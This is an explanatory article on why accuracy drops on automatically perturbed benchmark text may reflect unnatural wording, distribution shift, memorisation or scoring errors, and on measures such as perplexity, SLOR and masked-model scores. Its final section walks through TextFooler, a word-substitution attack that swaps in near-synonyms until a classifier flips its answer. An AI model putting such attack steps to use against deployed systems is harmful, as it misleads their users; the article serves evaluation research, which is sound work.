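# Naturalness loss and distribution shift in automatically perturbed test text

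## What can a drop in accuracy on perturbed text mean?

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A good score doesn't show whether the model could answer the same questions in different words, so evaluators edit the questions and run the test again. They usually use a program to make the edits, because there are often thousands of questions. Accuracy tends to fall, but automatic edits can produce text that nobody would write, and a model may fail on that text for reasons that have little to do with whether it can handle rewording.

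A perturbation is an edit to a test item that the evaluator intends to leave the correct answer unchanged. A model is invariant to such an edit if it gives the same answer before and after. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, uses "invariance" in much the same way, to mean that predictions stay stable under small edits that preserve meaning. It uses "equivariance" when an edit changes the meaning and the answer should change too.

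Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed categories, labels film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labels "The cast is strong and I enjoyed every minute" as positive. A program then uses a thesaurus to replace "strong" with "brawny", and the classifier labels the new sentence negative. "Brawny" is an odd word for a cast, but readers can still tell that the reviewer liked the film, so the correct label is still positive. If the evaluator does the same to 1,000 reviews and accuracy falls from 92% to 80%, the drop of 12 percentage points does not by itself show that the classifier cannot handle synonyms, because the odd wording may also have contributed.

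In symbols, let oᵢ be 1 if the model gets original item i right and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the same for the edited version. Over n items the drop is

Δ = (1/n) Σ (oᵢ − pᵢ).

Δ is the share of items that turn from right to wrong minus the share that turn from wrong to right. The 12-point drop could come from 120 losses and no gains, or from 170 losses and 50 gains. A drop of zero does not prove invariance, since losses and gains can cancel.

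Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, ran a small test on two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 300 school science questions from each of two sets. One model reworded the questions and the other answered them, and then they swapped roles. The wording of the answer options stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points; on 300 questions, a 6-point drop means 18 fewer correct answers. A program checked that each rewording contained some text, differed from the original and was not much shorter, but it did not check meaning or style. Navarro Carranza read through the rewordings and found some that had added or left out information.

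### Six explanations

At least six things could have produced the 12 points in the film example, alone or mixed together:

- The model lacks the invariance. It treats "strong" as a sign of praise and gives near-synonyms no such weight.
- The text is out of distribution, meaning unlike the text the model trained on. Hardly any review in the training data contained "brawny", and the classifier would do just as badly if the rare word had no bearing on the verdict, say "photoplay" for "film".
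- The edit changed the right answer. The thesaurus offers "risible" for "funny", and "a risible film" is an insult, so negative is now correct.
- The edit made the task harder. An arithmetic problem that said "24 apples" now says "half of 48 apples", which has the same answer and one more step.
- The model had memorised the original. The training data contained the review with its label, so the 92% was too high to begin with.
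- The scoring went wrong. The model answers "favourable" and the scoring program accepts only "positive".

Missing invariance and out-of-distribution text are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the same swap tests the synonym and introduces the rare word. But they predict different failures. A classifier that lacks the invariance should also fail when the substitute is an ordinary word that fits, such as "excellent", while one that fails on rare words should fail wherever the rare word appears.

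A drop in accuracy may also reflect memorisation, which is similarly hard to isolate. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, had leaked into training data, and changes of surface wording lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 points. Law and ethics had the largest drops, 19.8 points each, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models were relying on familiar wording. This explanation seems to fit the results only loosely, because the paper ranks science and technology subjects as the most contaminated, but the largest drops were in other subjects. Even when rewording prevents recall, the new wording may be clumsy, which could also lower accuracy.

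### Naturalness and distribution shift

Naturalness is how closely a text, even a single sentence, resembles what people write in the same setting. It includes fluency, grammaticality and ordinary word choice. Researchers often estimate it with perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less predictable to a language model. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between two sets of inputs, here between the perturbed items and either the originals or the training text.

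Naturalness loss and distribution shift often occur together, as with "brawny", but either can occur alone. "A baker sells 48,170 loaves at 3.85 each" is fluent English, but it is a shift if the training problems mostly had one- and two-digit numbers. GSM-Symbolic, a set of regenerated school mathematics problems, similarly puts new numbers into fluent text. A message like "wats the captial of france" is bad English and would look bizarre in a textbook, but it is normal in a chat window, so it may not be much of a shift for a model trained on a great deal of chat.

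*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reserves "distribution shift" for changes at the level of the whole data set and treats perturbations separately. In automatic testing the distinction blurs, since a program that puts a rare word into every review has shifted the whole set. The survey also describes a useful correction called effective robustness:

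ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies before and after the shift, and β(acc₁) is the expected accuracy after the shift for an ordinary model that also started at acc₁. If ordinary models at 92% fall to 77% on the brawny reviews, the classifier that fell to 80% has a ρ of plus 3. It is more robust than those models even though it dropped 12 points, but we can't tell from ρ why they all dropped.

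### Wrong scoring

Scoring, one of the six explanations, may account for much of the sensitivity reported in published studies. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that varied the wording of the instructions and details such as whether letters or numbers marked the options. They scored the results in two ways. The traditional, rigid method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options in multiple-choice questions. For open questions, it extracts an answer by fixed rules and matches it to the key. In the alternative method, a second language model judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

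On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of four models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The two scoring methods agreed closely on MATH, a set of competition problems where the rule-based scorer could already recognise equivalent algebraic expressions.

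Human annotators checked the judge on 600 answers per benchmark (50 questions under all 12 templates) and largely agreed with it. Their labels also show that some sensitivity is real. For 27% of the questions, they accepted the answer under some templates and rejected it under others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The result from Hua and colleagues is a strong reason to check the scoring in any perturbation test. It is a weaker reason to dismiss drops from edits to the question itself, because their templates varied only the instructions around the question.

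### How large the drops are now

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement by applying four groups of edits to well-known benchmarks. Word-level edits include typing errors, deleted function words, extra spaces and split or merged words. Padding puts stray characters at both ends of the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. For paraphrases, a language model rewrote the question. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points for the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, so a typical edit lowers accuracy by less. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are commercial models from 2025 that now have stronger successors, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The Llama models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

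| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The table gives mixed support to the idea that accuracy drops because the text becomes less natural. Claude's results seem to fit it, since Claude lost the most accuracy on edits that mangle the text and almost none on fluent paraphrases. But Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may also make the question easier by standardising its wording. GPT-5 does not fit the pattern, because it lost more on paraphrases than on padding or augmentation. The largest drop in the table, about 21 points, came from adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt, which leaves every word of the question intact.

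The drop in accuracy also depends on how heavily the text is perturbed. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error, far more than most people would leave in a message they wanted answered. Another study might use the same name for a much lighter setting. *perturber* (2026), a software catalogue of 68 perturbations, exists partly because different papers can use "typos" to mean different edits.

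Of the six explanations for a drop in accuracy, Brittlebench deals fairly well with changed answers. A language model judged 2,400 items with the riskiest word-level edits and found that all but five (99.8%) kept the information needed for the original answer. The failures came from edits such as splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities. However, human annotators agreed with the model on 94% of labels, so the true share of spoiled items could be a few points higher, which matters when the drop in accuracy is also a few points.

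It is less clear how much of a drop comes from scoring. For Claude Opus 4.5, typing errors, deleted function words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average in the main results. In a separate analysis of the same three edits, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where their program could not extract an answer, and the drop was 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.38 with it. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, so the gap only weakly suggests that extraction failures inflate the larger figure. A related problem is clearer in the results for program code. On HumanEval, where models write short functions and unit tests check them, word-level edits lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models had copied the prompt's broken spacing into their code, which then would not run even where the logic was right.

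Romanou and colleagues also split up the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 when an answer is correct and 0 when it is not, across all items and all edits. Then

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item comes from some questions being harder than others for the model. V_prompt comes from the same question flipping between right and wrong under different edits. An item adds nothing to V_prompt if the model always gets it right, and adds the most if the model gets it right under half of the edits. V_prompt made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each test ran only once, so V_prompt also includes random variation between runs, and Romanou and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. It also doesn't distinguish flips caused by strange text from flips caused by a missing invariance. Romanou and colleagues did not measure naturalness.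 They found that the edited texts were, on average, very similar to their originals, but a sentence can be similar to its original and still be something nobody would write.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in families of four. Of the 544, 316 combine text with an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all four questions in a family.

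The two figures behind that gap of about 11 points cover the same questions under different scoring rules, so the gap is not an accuracy drop under rewording. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model earns credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four tries on each of four questions. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The observed 85.8% is well above that, so the errors must cluster in a minority of families, and the fall can be explained without any sensitivity to wording. The variants may also change the objects or the layout of a picture, which can change the right answer, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Separate single-try scores for the original questions and their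 variants would come closer to a perturbation test. Even that comparison would be biased, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one model in their trial panel had got it wrong.

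## How is the naturalness of a text measured?

Most measures of naturalness are based on a language model. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. If the tokens that actually come next have low probabilities, the text is probably unlike the model's training data.

### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

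s(tᵢ) = −ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over the N tokens of a text:

PPL = exp[(1/N) Σ s(tᵢ)].

A perplexity of k means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options, as *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A perplexity of 1 means the model is certain of every token.

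Suppose the four tokens of a short text have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. Their surprisals are 1.61, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, the average is 1.15, and the perplexity is 3.16. A program then swaps the third word for a near-synonym with a probability of 0.0025, which is 100 times lower. That token's surprisal rises to 5.99, the average to 2.30, and the perplexity to 10.

In a text of 40 tokens, the same swap raises perplexity by only about 12%, a factor of 100^(1/40), because the extra surprisal of 4.61 is spread over ten times as many tokens. A swap can therefore put a glaringly unnatural word in a long film review and barely change its perplexity. Evaluators can avoid this dilution by reporting the total change in surprisal, which is 4.61 in both cases.

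The calculation assumes that the probabilities of the other tokens do not change. They usually do, because the model predicts every later word from text that now includes the swapped-in word. Scoring the whole edited text again captures these changes, which can be larger or smaller than the effect of the swap itself.

### Rare words and misplaced words

Perplexity rises by the same amount whether the new word is rare everywhere or common but wrong for its place. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, illustrate the problem with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Both are fluent, but a model will probably give the second a lower probability because "Tuvalu" is a rarer word. They recommend a score called SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which subtracts the rarity of the words:

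SLOR(S) = [ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S)] / |S|.

Here p_M(S) is the probability the model gives to the sentence, p_u(S) is the product of its tokens' probabilities without context, and |S| is the number of tokens. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that SLOR is the average pointwise mutual information between each token and the text before it, which measures how much more probable the context makes each token than it would be on its own.

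Zipf frequency measures how rare a word is, regardless of context. It is the base-10 logarithm of the word's occurrences per billion words, so a word that occurs once per million words has a Zipf frequency of 3, and a word 100 times rarer has a Zipf frequency of 1. The University of Nottingham's *Search/Filter words* page, which gives Zipf values for British English, treats 1 to 3 as low frequency and 4 to 7 as high. A logarithmic scale suits people as well as models, because going from one occurrence per million to two speeds up human word recognition about as much as going from ten to twenty.

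The table compares three swaps in the four-token example. In each of them the third token becomes 100 times less probable in context.

| New word compared with the old one | Perplexity | Change in SLOR | Change in Zipf frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer overall | 3.16 to 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 times rarer overall | 3.16 to 10 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Equally common | 3.16 to 10 | −1.15 | 0 |

Perplexity doesn't distinguish a rare word from one that doesn't fit its context. If perplexity rises and SLOR doesn't change, the new word is rare but fits about as well as the old one. If SLOR also falls, the new word doesn't fit its context. SLOR can even rise after a substitution that looks bad. A word that is 1,000 times rarer overall but only 100 times less probable in context would raise it by 0.58.

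Reporting SLOR alone in a perturbation study would be a mistake because SLOR is designed to remove the effect of rare wording from the score, and rare wording is one of the suspected causes of the accuracy drop.

Kann and colleagues compared the measures with human fluency ratings of 2,955 sentences that four programs had shortened. Three to five people rated each sentence from 1 to 3. SLOR had a correlation of 0.454 with the ratings, average log probability 0.403, and perplexity 0.325. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability, so the two rank sentences in the same order. Perplexity did worse only because the exponential gives a few very strange sentences enormous values, which is a good reason to analyse the logarithm of perplexity instead.

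None of these correlations is high, partly because the raters agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.337, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The measures also did worse on sentences of similar quality. Within the output of any one program, SLOR's correlation with the ratings was between 0.257 and 0.363. That is discouraging for perturbed test sets, in which one program usually makes all the edits. SLOR is not always the best choice either. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that it performed poorly with the models tested there.

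### Fitting the correction to human ratings

SLOR subtracts the full rarity of the words for every model, which may be too much. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced the fixed correction with one they fitted to human ratings. They call the result MORCELA:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ.

Here p is the log probability of the sentence under the model, u is the sum of the unigram log probabilities of its tokens, and ℓ is its length in tokens. The parameters β and γ set the strength of the corrections for frequency and length. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is SLOR.

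Native English speakers in the United States had rated 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal on a scale from 1 to 7. Tjuatja and colleagues scored the same sentences with two families of open models, ranging from 14 million to 30 billion parameters. MORCELA's correlation with the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and up to 0.33 higher than raw log probability's. At best, MORCELA closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and 0.86, the correlation between two random halves of the raters.

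The best β was below 1 for every model and tended to be lower for larger ones. Larger models are better at using context to predict a rare word, such as the name of a chemical in a scientific article. The word is then more probable in context than its overall rarity would suggest, so subtracting all of the rarity makes the sentence's score too high. With β at 0.8, the swap in the first row of the table would lower the score by 0.23 but leave SLOR unchanged.

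The improvement is probably smaller for most perturbation tests than these correlations suggest. Most of the gain came from the length parameter γ, and adjusting β alone did little or nothing. When a program replaces a word without changing the number of tokens, γ/ℓ is the same for the original and edited sentences and cancels out of the comparison.

### Masked-model scores

A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. That suits swaps in the middle of a sentence, since the words after the swap also affect whether it fits. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) tested a sentence score that works this way and proposed a pseudo-perplexity to go with it. The evaluator hides each token in turn, takes the log probability that the model gives to it, and adds these up:

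PLL(S) = Σ ln p(tᵢ | all the other tokens).

PLL stands for pseudo-log-likelihood. It is "pseudo" because the sum is not the logarithm of any real probability for the whole sentence.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found a flaw in the score that matters a great deal for perturbed text. BERT has no single token for "souvenir", so it splits the word into "so", "uven" and "ir". When only one piece is hidden, the other two make it easy to predict. The rare word therefore gets a high score, even if it is unexpected in that sentence. Among their short test sentences, those with more tokens tended to get better scores, although each extra token should have made a sentence less probable.

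They fix this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. The corrected scores followed word frequency more closely and agreed better with those of GPT-2, an open left-to-right model that OpenAI released in 2019. Hiding every piece of the word at once penalized rare words too heavily. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs (sentences that differ only in the grammatical feature under test), the correction raised the accuracy of four models by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The error in the uncorrected score is likely to be larger in a test set full of thesaurus words, where it would make the edits look more natural than they are.

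Masked models seem to follow human judgement fairly well. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews experiments in which BERT and XLNet, another model that uses context from both sides, reached correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 with human ratings. An older left-to-right network had reached 0.53 in an earlier experiment, but the newer models also had a better architecture, so the two-sided context may not explain all of the improvement. The best formula for BERT and XLNet adjusted for length but not for word frequency, which agrees with Tjuatja and colleagues' finding that better models need less correction for rare words.

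Kauf and Ivanova mention another weakness, which also affects left-to-right scores. When several words would fit a sentence well, the probability is split among them, so each scores lower. "Laptop" may score badly in a sentence where it is natural, only because "computer" would fit as well.

### Error counts and human raters

A grammar checker such as LanguageTool counts violations of fixed rules, including misspellings, doubled words and verbs that don't agree with their subjects. The count is easy to explain and works well for edits that introduce typing errors. It is much less useful for synonym swaps, because a sentence like "The cast is brawny" breaks no rule. Checkers also tend to flag unusual names and technical terms that are correct. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* kept the number of misspellings separate from the probability scores, which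 seems sensible because the two measure different things.

Human ratings are the most direct measure of naturalness. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) defines the acceptability of a sentence as how natural it appears to native speakers, and researchers usually ask people to score it on a scale. Because one rating covers grammar, word choice and plausibility, researchers cannot tell from a low rating alone which of them is at fault.

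People also rate bad sentences higher and good ones lower when they read other text first than when they see the sentence alone. Lappin attributes this partly to the effort of taking in the earlier text and partly to relevant context helping readers with a clumsy sentence. An awkward sentence may therefore score poorly alone but pass almost unnoticed inside a long test question. For a perturbation study, it is probably better to show raters the whole item, since that is what the model receives.

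People can also miss that a sentence makes no sense. "More students have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine, but it compares a number of students with nothing. In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) collected ratings from 494 people, who found such sentences about as acceptable as sensible ones. High ratings for an edited item therefore don't prove that it kept its meaning.

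Asking a language model to rate naturalness is cheaper than asking people. In an experiment that Lappin describes, InternVL3-8B's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings, compared with 0.72 for the same model's probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 0.84 and 0.79. The ratings from a third model, llava-1.5, had a correlation of only 0.39, although its probabilities matched human ratings about as well as the other models' did. Lappin attributes the low figure to the model not having been trained to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues are more cautious about asking for ratings, because a model may handle grammar well and still misinterpret a question about grammaticality. Evaluators who want to use a model as a rater should first compare its ratings with some human ratings of the same kind of text.

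### What distorts perplexity

Perplexity remains the most convenient measure, but it also depends on several things that have little to do with naturalness, including text length. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 to score 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles. The scores should have been fairly similar if perplexity measured quality, but most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer texts scored lower. The scores became reasonably steady only above about 100 tokens, which is longer than many benchmark questions.

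Wang and colleagues then damaged the texts by repeating their endings. Repeating the last ten tokens once lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 36, and perplexity rose, as it should have, for only 2.4% of the texts. With twelve repetitions, the average fell below 5. Repeating only the last token once lowered the average to 235, but perplexity rose for 70% of the texts, so a few extreme values must have driven the average down. Studies that report only mean perplexity can be misleading for the same reason.

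Punctuation also had a large effect. Removing the last punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. The increase is defensible, since encyclopedia sentences nearly always end with a full stop and a missing one is unexpected. But it can mislead evaluators. If a program swaps one word and also drops the final full stop, the missing full stop may cause most of the rise in perplexity.

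Comparing each edited item with its own original removes much of the length problem but not the others, and a newer scoring model doesn't remove them either. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-13B as the scorer, a much larger and more recent model than GPT-2. Among a handful of example texts, one full of repetitions and one with very simple words and structure still had the lowest perplexities. A short, well-formed text that used "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest.

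*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) tries to deal with repetition by combining perplexity with variety:

Fluency-Diversity Rate = (Dist₂)² / ln PPL,

where Dist₂ measures the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. A varied text with Dist₂ of 0.9 and a perplexity of 20 scores 0.27. A repetitive one with Dist₂ of 0.3 and a perplexity of 5 scores 0.06, even though its perplexity is much better. The formula handles the extreme cases well, but the choice of a square is rather arbitrary, and another exponent would rank some texts differently.

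### When perplexity is too low

If naturalness means resemblance to what people write, lower perplexity is not always better, because human writing is not very predictable. Many studies nonetheless treat it as better. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) compared human writing with the output of models trained to imitate it. Under GPT-2, the human text had a perplexity of 23.69 and Mistral-7B's output had 9.03. If lower perplexity were better, the imitation would count as far more fluent than the human text.

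Rewriting by a language model also tends to lower perplexity. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote personal stories whose average perplexity under GPT-2 was 22.8. GPT-5.4 lowered it to 17.7, Claude Sonnet to 20.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.8, so the size of the drop evidently depends on the rewriting model.

Perturbation studies often use a language model to paraphrase their questions, which may well make the text smoother. If the paraphrased test set has lower perplexity than the original, its distribution has still shifted. It is better to compare the edited items' scores with the range for human writing in the same setting, and to count a large gap in either direction as a loss of naturalness.

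### Unlikely messages and ungrammatical sentences

Even a perfect model of English would give low probabilities to many good sentences, because people seldom have reason to say them. Hu and colleagues make this precise. In their account a speaker first chooses a message m and then puts it into words, either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

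P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m).

Suppose that errors are rare and have a probability of roughly ε. For a grammatical sentence s and a version s′ with one error, the sum then reduces to approximately

ln P(s) ≈ ln P(m) and ln P(s′) ≈ ln P(m) + ln ε + c,

where c is roughly constant. Both sentences inherit the probability of the message. If one message has a probability of 10⁻⁸, another has 10⁻¹², and an error costs a factor of 1,000, then the faulty version of the first (10⁻¹¹) is still ten times more probable than the correct version of the second. GPT-2 behaves much like this. It finds "The moons emerge" more surprising than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth talk about one moon.

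Subtracting one line from the other removes P(m) and leaves only the penalty for the error. This is the argument for using minimal pairs, whose two sentences carry nearly the same message.

Hu and colleagues tested the account with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B on five sets of English sentences. When they pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing, even the best scores, SLOR and average log probability, separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUC of no more than 0.75. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is guessing. Within minimal pairs, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

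The contrast is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is smaller than it may sound, because chance is 50% for both figures and pairing the sentences gains perhaps five points over the best unpaired score. Stronger evidence is that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and did so less closely when the sentences differed more in meaning. This pattern would not appear if probability depended on grammar alone.

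Evaluators should not discard every item above a perplexity threshold, because that would remove good questions about unusual things and keep bad questions about common ones. The change in perplexity from the original to the edited item is more informative, at least for edits such as typing errors that keep the message fixed. It is harder to interpret for synonym swaps, because the theory treats a choice between two correct wordings as part of the message. Using "brawny" for "strong" therefore counts as an improbable message, as does an unusual number, and not as an error.

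### Background shift and semantic shift

A text can also be out of distribution in ways that affect the task differently. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of an input into two groups. Semantic features, such as "best" or "beautifully" in a review, help to predict the label, and a change in them is a semantic shift. Background features, such as whether the review says "movie" or "book", are independent of the label, and a change in them is a background shift. In the running example of film reviews, replacing "film" with "photoplay" is a background shift, while replacing "strong" with "brawny" changes a word that expresses the reviewer's opinion.

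Arora and colleagues compared two ways of detecting such shifts. The first used the perplexity of the input under a GPT-2 model further trained on the original data. The second used a RoBERTa classifier's confidence in its prediction, on the theory that confidence is lower for unfamiliar input. Perplexity was better at detecting background shifts. It distinguished long film reviews from short ones with an AUC of 0.98, against 0.66 for confidence. Confidence was better at detecting semantic shifts, such as news stories on topics absent from the training data, with an AUC of 0.79, against 0.60 for perplexity.

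Both methods mostly failed on challenge data, which are test items that researchers design to expose a weakness. The table shows the AUC for several such sets. The task was natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), and the original data came from the MNLI dataset. The last column shows the AUC of a simple word-count classifier trained on labelled examples of both the original and the challenge data.

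| Challenge data | Perplexity | Confidence | Trained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: template sentences with many shared words | 0.98 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Misspelling in one word of the premise | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| "And true is true" added once to the hypothesis | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| "And true is true" added five times to the premise | 0.20 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| One word replaced by its antonym | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

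The exception is HANS, which perplexity identified almost perfectly. An AUC far below 0.5 means that the altered items looked more normal than the originals. Arora and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since the antonym items repeat nearly the whole premise in the hypothesis, and repeated text is easy to predict. Perplexity probably failed to detect the misspellings because it averages the effect of one misspelled word over the whole item, and that effect is then much smaller than the ordinary differences between items.

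The last column shows that a small change in perplexity doesn't prove that the edited text is normal. A very simple classifier, once trained on examples, detected a shift in every set. Evaluators could run the same test on their own perturbed items. If a word-count classifier can tell them from the originals, the edits have shifted the distribution, whatever the perplexity.

However, a shift that is easy to detect doesn't always lower accuracy. RoBERTa trained on short film reviews scored 93.8% on other film reviews and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses, even though perplexity distinguished the two kinds of review with an AUC of 0.99. On inference data, accuracy sometimes fell sharply. A model trained on SNLI, a set of simple inference questions, scored 90.1% on SNLI but 67.5% on another set called RTE. These comparisons use different questions as well as different language, so RTE may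 simply be harder. Still, the Yelp result shows that measuring unnaturalness can't replace measuring its effect on accuracy.

### Which model should do the scoring?

All the probability scores depend on the model that supplies the probabilities. GPT-2 is still a common choice, and *Voice Under Revision* used its smallest version in 2026. It is free, runs on almost any computer, and is independent of the models under test. But it is a poor guide to which text a current model would give a low probability, especially in misspelt chat messages.

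The tested model is the obvious scorer when the concern is that the text was unfamiliar to it, but memorisation can distort its scores. Suppose the model has memorised the original item in the worked example and gives the third token a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.25. Swapping that token for a word with a probability of 0.0025 then adds 5.98 to the surprisal instead of 4.61. The edit looks about 30% more damaging to naturalness than it was, because memorisation made the original's surprisal too low.

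An older scorer can help avoid memorisation, because a model from 2019 can't have memorised a question that somebody wrote in 2021. This fails when the benchmark took its text from older websites. Another option is to use text that appeared online after the models' training ended, as researchers did in the rating experiment that Lappin describes. Evaluators can check whether the edits raise surprisal as much in newly written questions as in the public benchmark.

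Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities of their input tokens, so evaluators have to use an open model as a stand-in. Its perplexities mean little in absolute terms. Lappin reports that the same samples of human writing from the web had a perplexity of 9.39 under InternVL3, 14.21 under Qwen3-VL and 37.00 under Llama 4 Scout. The web text also had a higher perplexity than a set of human stories under Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout, but a lower one under InternVL3. These differences arise partly because models divide text into tokens differently, which changes any average per token. A reasonable precaution is to use two or three stand-ins and report where their results differ.

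SLOR and MORCELA also need word frequencies, which ideally come from the scorer's own training data. When that data was not public, Hu and colleagues counted tokens in a large public sample of web text. Tjuatja and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 stretches of text and averaged the probability it gave to each token, assuming that its output resembles its training data. For program code, researchers usually report the average surprisal itself, which they call cross-entropy.

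Larger scoring models fit human acceptability ratings better, but Tjuatja and colleagues cite work showing that they predict human reading times worse, because they are too good at anticipating rare words. A large model may assign only mild surprisal to "brawny" in a review where the word makes a reader stop and look twice.

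## How unnatural are automatically perturbed test sets?

How unnatural an edited test set looks depends mostly on how the program chooses its edits. Some programs apply a fixed rule, such as swapping two letters or deleting every "the". Word-substitution attacks replace words with near-synonyms until a model changes its answer. They take the new words from a list of similar words, or hide a word and use a masked language model to fill the gap. Evaluators can also use a language model to reword the whole question, which is practical even for very large benchmarks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to reword nearly 54,000 questions.

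Most of the detailed studies in which people rated edited text date from 2020 to 2024 and concern attacks on small classifiers. They are out of date as a guide to what models can do, but they still help explain why edited text turns out odd. Some of the same causes affect newer rewriting methods.

### How a word-substitution program works

TextFooler, a program from 2019, is a typical example. It starts with an item that the classifier gets right and goes through four steps:

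1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the right answer falls. For a word wᵢ in a text x with the correct label y, the influence is I(wᵢ) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without wᵢ).
2. It takes the most influential word and looks up its nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. These are lists of numbers, arranged so that words with related meanings have similar numbers.
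3. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech, or that change the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score.
4. It tries the remaining neighbours. If one of them changes the classifier's answer, the program stops. Otherwise it keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier is 97% confident that "The cast is strong and I enjoyed every minute" is positive. Its confidence is 70% without "enjoyed" and 82% without "strong", so the words' influences are 0.27 and 0.15, and the program starts with "enjoyed". The best substitute it finds is "relished", which lowers confidence to 60%. It keeps that word and then replaces "strong" with "brawny", which changes the classifier's answer. The resulting sentence is "The cast is brawny and I relished every minute".

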